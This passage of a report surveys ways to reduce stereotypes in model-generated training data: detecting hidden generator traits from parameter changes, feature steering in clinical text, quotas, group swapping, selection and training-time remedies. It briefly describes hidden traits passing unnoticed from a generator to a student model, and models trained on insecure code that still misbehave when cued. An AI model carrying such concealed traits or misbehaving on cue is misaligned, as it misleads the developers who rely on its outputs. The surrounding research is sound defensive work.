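The harder problem is knowing what to test for. Egan and colleagues observe that researchers can test directly for a trait they know about, and that the real danger is a trait nobody thought of. This problem is somewhat less serious for stereotypes than for other traits because researchers have long lists of groups and common beliefs about them, but those lists still miss stereotypes specific to one country or to a combination of groups.

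In October 2026, Egan and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't require the trait in advance. A developer has one generator write datasets for several different tasks, fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each, and records how the parameters change. Skills that only some tasks need should change the parameters by different amounts from one dataset to the next. A trait of the generator should change them by a similar amount every time. The method measures this with a ratio:

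inconsistency = variance of the change across datasets / (average change)²

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four datasets move a model by 6, 0, 1 and 5 units in a direction related to arithmetic, and by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 units in a direction related to owls. The average change is three times as large for arithmetic, but the inconsistency is about 0.72 for arithmetic and 0.005 for owls. The method gives more weight to consistent directions, so the owl direction stands out despite its smaller average change.

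The developer then exaggerates the change in that direction and observes what the model writes. In the experiments, models with a hidden preference began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. Removing the direction suppressed the preference and had little effect on performance at the task.

The method always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and only with animals. The method would probably miss a stereotype that the base model already has, because it examines only what training changes. It also requires several datasets from the same generator, so a developer who has downloaded only one finished dataset can't use it.

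A developer in that position depends on records of which model wrote the text, and these may be incomplete. Generating the text with a model whose base differs from the student's should prevent most subliminal learning, but companies don't always disclose which models share a base. Model-written pages in a web crawl usually have no such record.

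## Rewriting and rebalancing the data instead of deleting from it

Deleting items shrinks a dataset, often in ways that hurt small groups, and it can't correct a skew that appears only across many items. Developers can instead change what the generator writes, edit the finished items, or change how the next model learns from them.

### Instructions and steering

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Le Jeune and colleagues found in StereoTales that even explicitly telling the model to avoid stereotypes left most of the harmful associations in place. Ahsan and Wallace (2025) compared this kind of instruction with changing the model's internal activity in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*

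Researchers used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which a person can describe in a few words. They ran hospital discharge notes through two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to the words "African American" and also to things like cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

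Ahsan and Wallace then artificially increased this feature while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one, yet none of the models' written explanations mentioned race. Increasing a feature for white patients changed little. These results are strong evidence that the feature affects the answers, but weaker evidence that race alone does, because the feature also responds to violence.

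Next, the models wrote 500 clinical vignettes for each of three conditions, first with an ordinary prompt, then with an added instruction to avoid stereotyped demographics, and finally with the feature set to zero.

| Condition and model | Black patients, ordinary prompt (%) | With the instruction (%) | With the feature at zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, 2B | 88 | 64 | 46 |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy, 2B | 85 | 71 | 52 |
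| Uterine fibroids, 9B | 99 | 84 | 73 |

Steering the feature worked better than the instruction, but Ahsan and Wallace had chosen conditions that the feature responds to strongly. They also count a lower share as better without giving a real-world share to aim for.

The result was reversed on more realistic tasks, in which the models read a patient's notes and either judged the risk of one of these conditions or decided whether to give pain medication. Setting several race features to zero changed the models' leaning towards "yes" or "no" by less than 3 percent. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap between Black and white patients in four of five tests. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected and made the model lean towards "yes" for white patients. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in complex notes the model's representation of race overlaps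 with medical concepts, so removing one could damage the other.

### Quotas

With a quota, the developer decides what share of the items each group should have and writes the group into the right number of prompts. To measure how far a dataset is from its target, Görge and colleagues use half the sum of the gaps:

distance = ½ × Σ |actual share of group i − target share of group i|

About 72 percent of the gendered words in the data refer to men and 28 percent to women. The distance from equal shares is ½ × (0.22 + 0.22) = 0.22, so about 22 percent of the gendered words would have to switch gender to make the shares equal.

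A quota corrects only the counts it covers. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, the name classifier put 74.4 percent of GPT-3.5's British patients in the "White British" group, exactly the census share. A check of that figure alone would have missed the other imbalances. The classifier found no Asian or Black patients, although these groups make up 12.7 percent of the population. About 65 percent of the patients were men, and none was younger than 25 or older than 47. GPT-4-mini, the other model, used only nine different full names for 250 patients, and 186 of them were called John.

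The classifier may have missed some patients from minorities, since a Black patient can also have a name like John Smith. The study didn't test quotas or analyse the patients' stories, so its conclusion that better prompts could "rebalance head counts" but wouldn't guarantee stereotype-free narratives is an untested argument.

The argument is sound, though. Suppose a developer orders 500 vignettes about immigrants and 500 about other patients. If 150 of the immigrants miss an appointment and only 25 of the others do, the groups are equal in size but the data still contains the stereotype that immigrants miss appointments. This is similar to the skew in women's incomes in Recasens and colleagues' experiment.

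The developer could set quotas for combinations of group and trait, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five ethnic groups, two sexes, four age bands and three income levels make 120 combinations, or about eight vignettes for each in a set of 1,000. Each additional yes-or-no trait, such as missed appointments, halves the number of vignettes per combination.

The training experiments by Li and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether quotas help. The researchers attribute the large hiring disparities after training on text from the neutral prompt to that text's lack of gender balance, but training on text from prompts that specified a person's gender still widened the pay gap.

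### Swapping the group

Group-swapped rewriting, or counterfactual data augmentation, is meant to weaken the link between a group and a trait. A program replaces words that signal one group with words for another and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. In the two-sided version, the developer keeps both the original and the swapped copy.

If 30 of 100 immigrants and 70 of 900 other patients in a set of vignettes miss an appointment, a two-sided swap produces 1,000 vignettes about immigrants and 1,000 about other patients, with 100 patients in each group missing an appointment. The lift falls from 3 to exactly 1. The swap also brings the lift to 1 for every other trait, including those nobody thought to count, provided that the program changes every cue to the patient's group. If it changes "immigrant" but leaves the patient's accent, part of the link remains.

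Görge and colleagues used a one-sided swap, which replaces the original sentence and so keeps the dataset the same size. The simple version of their program swapped words referring to the larger group half the time. The careful version skipped sentences about politics or history and calculated how many changes it needed. A language model chose most of the new words, and a further step checked grammar and facts. One person reviewed 100 results from each version. A result counted as correct if the swap made sense or if the program was right to leave the sentence unchanged.

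| Attribute and version | Sentences changed | Distance from equal shares, before and after | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, simple | 190,000 | 0.216 → 0.121 | 40 |
| Gender, careful | 80,000 | 0.216 → 0.080 | 77 |
| Age, simple | 18,000 | 0.355 → 0.054 | 23 |
| Age, careful | 1,300 | 0.355 → 0.334 | 78 |
| Religion, simple | 6,100 | 0.409 → 0.217 | 6 |
| Religion, careful | 1,200 | 0.409 → 0.378 | 46 |

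The careful version works reasonably well for gender because English sentences often include "he" or "she" when gender doesn't matter. "The engineer said she would review the code" still makes sense with "he". For age and religion, the developer has to choose between a more balanced dataset full of errors and a more accurate one that is almost as skewed as before. Writers seldom mention religion unless it is relevant, and a sentence about a Muslim observing Ramadan no longer makes sense if "Muslim" is changed to "Buddhist".

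Another weakness of the one-sided swap is that it only turned men into women, so the data gained female engineers but no male nurses. Görge and colleagues think this helps explain why their trained models wrote about women more often in both stereotypically female and stereotypically male jobs.

#### Rewriting after the swap

Simple swaps can also make text unnatural, and training on that text can make a model worse at language in general. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger model to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then drops the rewrites whose meaning is most uncertain to the model being trained, for example the worst 30 percent. It reports less bias than with simple swaps and no loss of language ability in five models, from BERT to Llama-3.2-1B.

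All five are small, and several are old. The main bias tests were StereoSet, which has many faulty items, and the similar CrowS-Pairs. The larger model also generates text, so the context it adds could introduce new stereotypes.

Model-written rewrites don't always reduce bias more than simple swaps do. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) reports that such rewrites cut the gap between men and women in a classifier's results from 7.2 to 1.9 percentage points, but its own table shows a gap of only 0.7 points with simple swapping. The paper presents the rewrites as the better method, and they did give higher overall accuracy.

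### Choosing among several versions

A developer can also have the generator write each item several times and keep the best version. Unlike a filter, this method always leaves one version of every item, so no topic or group disappears. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, called it active inheritance, in contrast to the passive inheritance of whatever traits a generator happens to have. For an unwanted property such as toxicity, the rule is:

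chosen version = the y among y₁, …, yₖ with the lowest toxicity(y)

Researchers collected several answers to each prompt, either from five models or repeatedly from one, and trained Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B on the least toxic answers. As a control, they trained the same models on answers picked at random. They then measured expected maximum toxicity, a score based on the most toxic of several answers a model gives to each prompt.

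| Model and source of the versions | Before training | Random version | Least toxic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, one model | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 |
| Llama 2, five models | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 |
| Mixtral, one model | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 |
| Mixtral, five models | 65.2 | 72.6 | 42.5 |

The control makes this good evidence that the selection itself reduced toxicity. But the score doesn't measure whether the answers were still useful. In one published example, the retrained model replaced an insulting political rant with a refusal to write profanity, which counts as a success under this score.

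The method is harder to apply to stereotypes. A program can score any text for toxicity, but Shimabucoro and colleagues measured social bias with benchmarks that test a whole model and can't score a single answer. A model judge could score each version for stereotypes, but it would miss the same implied stereotypes it misses as a filter. The rule also can't correct a pattern across the whole dataset if it picks each version without regard to the others it picks.

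*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) moves the selection used in previous work to an earlier step, choosing the examples that a generator imitates based on what the model in training still needs to learn. The generated text partly took on the properties of the chosen examples, and simple selection rules worked better than elaborate scoring by a model judge. The aim was efficient training, not fairness, but a developer could choose examples for their balance in the same way.

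### Changing how the model learns

Li and colleagues tested three ways to use biased synthetic text while limiting what the model learns from it. The first places a warning before each synthetic text: "The following text may contain bias." The second masks group details. It replaces names and words such as "Arabic" with a placeholder, and "he" or "she" with "they". The third adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

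L_align = (E_real[φ(x, y)] − E_synthetic[φ(x, y)])²

Here φ(x, y) is the embedding, or list of numbers, for a question x and its answer y, and E is the average over all real or all synthetic examples. If embeddings had only two numbers, and the averages were (1, 3) for real text and (2, 1) for synthetic text, the term would be (1 − 2)² + (3 − 1)² = 5. Training would push the two averages together.

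The table summarises the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The percentages are bias ratios, meaning the share of the training set that is synthetic. "Explicit comparisons" are prompts that describe two people by traits such as gender or culture and ask about both.

| Task | Warning | Masking | Loss term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming professions from women's biographies | Best overall, but weak at 5% with some comparisons | Helped least | Best for explicit comparisons, at every ratio |
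| Recommending salaries | Helped at every ratio with three kinds of prompt | Weak, especially at high ratios | Helped in nearly all cases |
| Hiring | Small gain, only at 5% | Weak, especially at high ratios | Helped at 5, 10 and 20% |
| Detecting prejudice and insults | Some gains where the bias was explicit | Small gains, mainly at 5% | Helped with explicit comparisons |
| Writing stories | Helped only with explicit comparisons | Some gains at 5 and 10% with one kind of prompt | Slight gains with prompts that combined traits |

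The loss term did best on the gender tasks where the model had to make a recommendation. But at a ratio of 50 percent, some of its results were still slightly worse than those of a model trained on no synthetic text. None of the methods worked reliably for stories, the task closest to ordinary writing.

Even these modest gains are uncertain. The p-values for the average effects are 0.036 for the warning, 0.049 for masking and 0.022 for the loss term. Multiplying each by three, a simple correction for testing three methods, puts them all above the usual threshold of 0.05. Li and colleagues also concentrated on the kinds of bias that had done the most damage. Some of that damage was probably due to chance, so the results might have improved in a second round of training even without a remedy.

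The loss term can fail, perhaps because its formula compares only averages, and very different sets of texts can have the same average. The formula also doesn't account for which group a text describes. If the synthetic text swapped men's and women's typical traits, the overall average might hardly change.

#### Asking for the unwanted trait

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed a method that resembles the warning but does nearly the opposite. They put an instruction asking for the unwanted trait before the training text, and leave it out when the model is in use. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

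They suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The wording of the instruction also matters. When they trained models on insecure code, an instruction that described the fault prevented wider bad behaviour, but a similar instruction that didn't mention the fault did not.

By analogy, a developer could place "You describe immigrants as unreliable" before the biased vignettes. But none of the traits in these tests was a social stereotype, and the developer would have to know roughly which stereotype to name. The trait may also remain in the model, since some models trained this way on insecure code still misbehaved when a later prompt told them they write such code.

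### Which mix to aim for

Rebalancing a dataset requires a target, and researchers disagree about what it should be. Görge and colleagues aim for equal shares for each group by default but accept that some uses need shares that match the real population. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* uses the census as its target. Masking instead removes mentions of the group altogether.

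Uterine fibroids, which are benign growths in the womb, show how these targets conflict. They are more common in Black women, but Gemma's 99 percent is far too high. Suppose, with invented figures, that Black women make up 15 percent of all women and are three times as likely as other women to have fibroids. Their share of patients is then:

(0.15 × 3) / (0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × 1) ≈ 0.35

Matching real prevalence therefore requires 35 percent, giving two groups equal shares requires 50 percent, and removal requires vignettes that don't mention race. Even the steered model's 73 percent is too high for either of the first two.

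Matching real prevalence suits a diagnostic model, but it leaves few examples of small groups. If a group has 1 percent of the cases, a set of 1,000 vignettes contains about ten about that group, too few to show how varied its members are.

Equal shares solve that problem and may suit teaching. But if a developer balances the vignettes for every disease this way, a patient's race no longer helps predict the diagnosis. A model trained on these vignettes could not learn from them that fibroids are three times as common in one group.

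Removing race makes sense when race should not affect the answer, as in a decision about pain relief, but it is hard to do completely. Only 4.3 percent of the hospital notes in Ahsan and Wallace's study mentioned race, yet their single feature still separated Black from white patients better than chance, scoring 0.63 and 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing race would also hide real differences in risk. Ahsan and Wallace argue against forcing a medical model to give every group the same rate of positive answers, because the model might then ignore relevant clinical facts. They want to remove race only from judgments where it is irrelevant, such as what a patient's own notes reveal.

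A developer can meet the first two targets with one dataset by generating equal numbers of vignettes for each group and then weighting them. The weight for each group is its target share divided by its actual share. To get from 50 to 35 percent, each vignette about a Black woman counts as 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7 of an item in training, and each of the others as 0.65 / 0.50 = 1.3. The model then trains on vignettes about many different Black women but still learns the real rate. But weighting can't add a group that the generator never wrote about, and it doesn't remove stereotypes within the vignettes.
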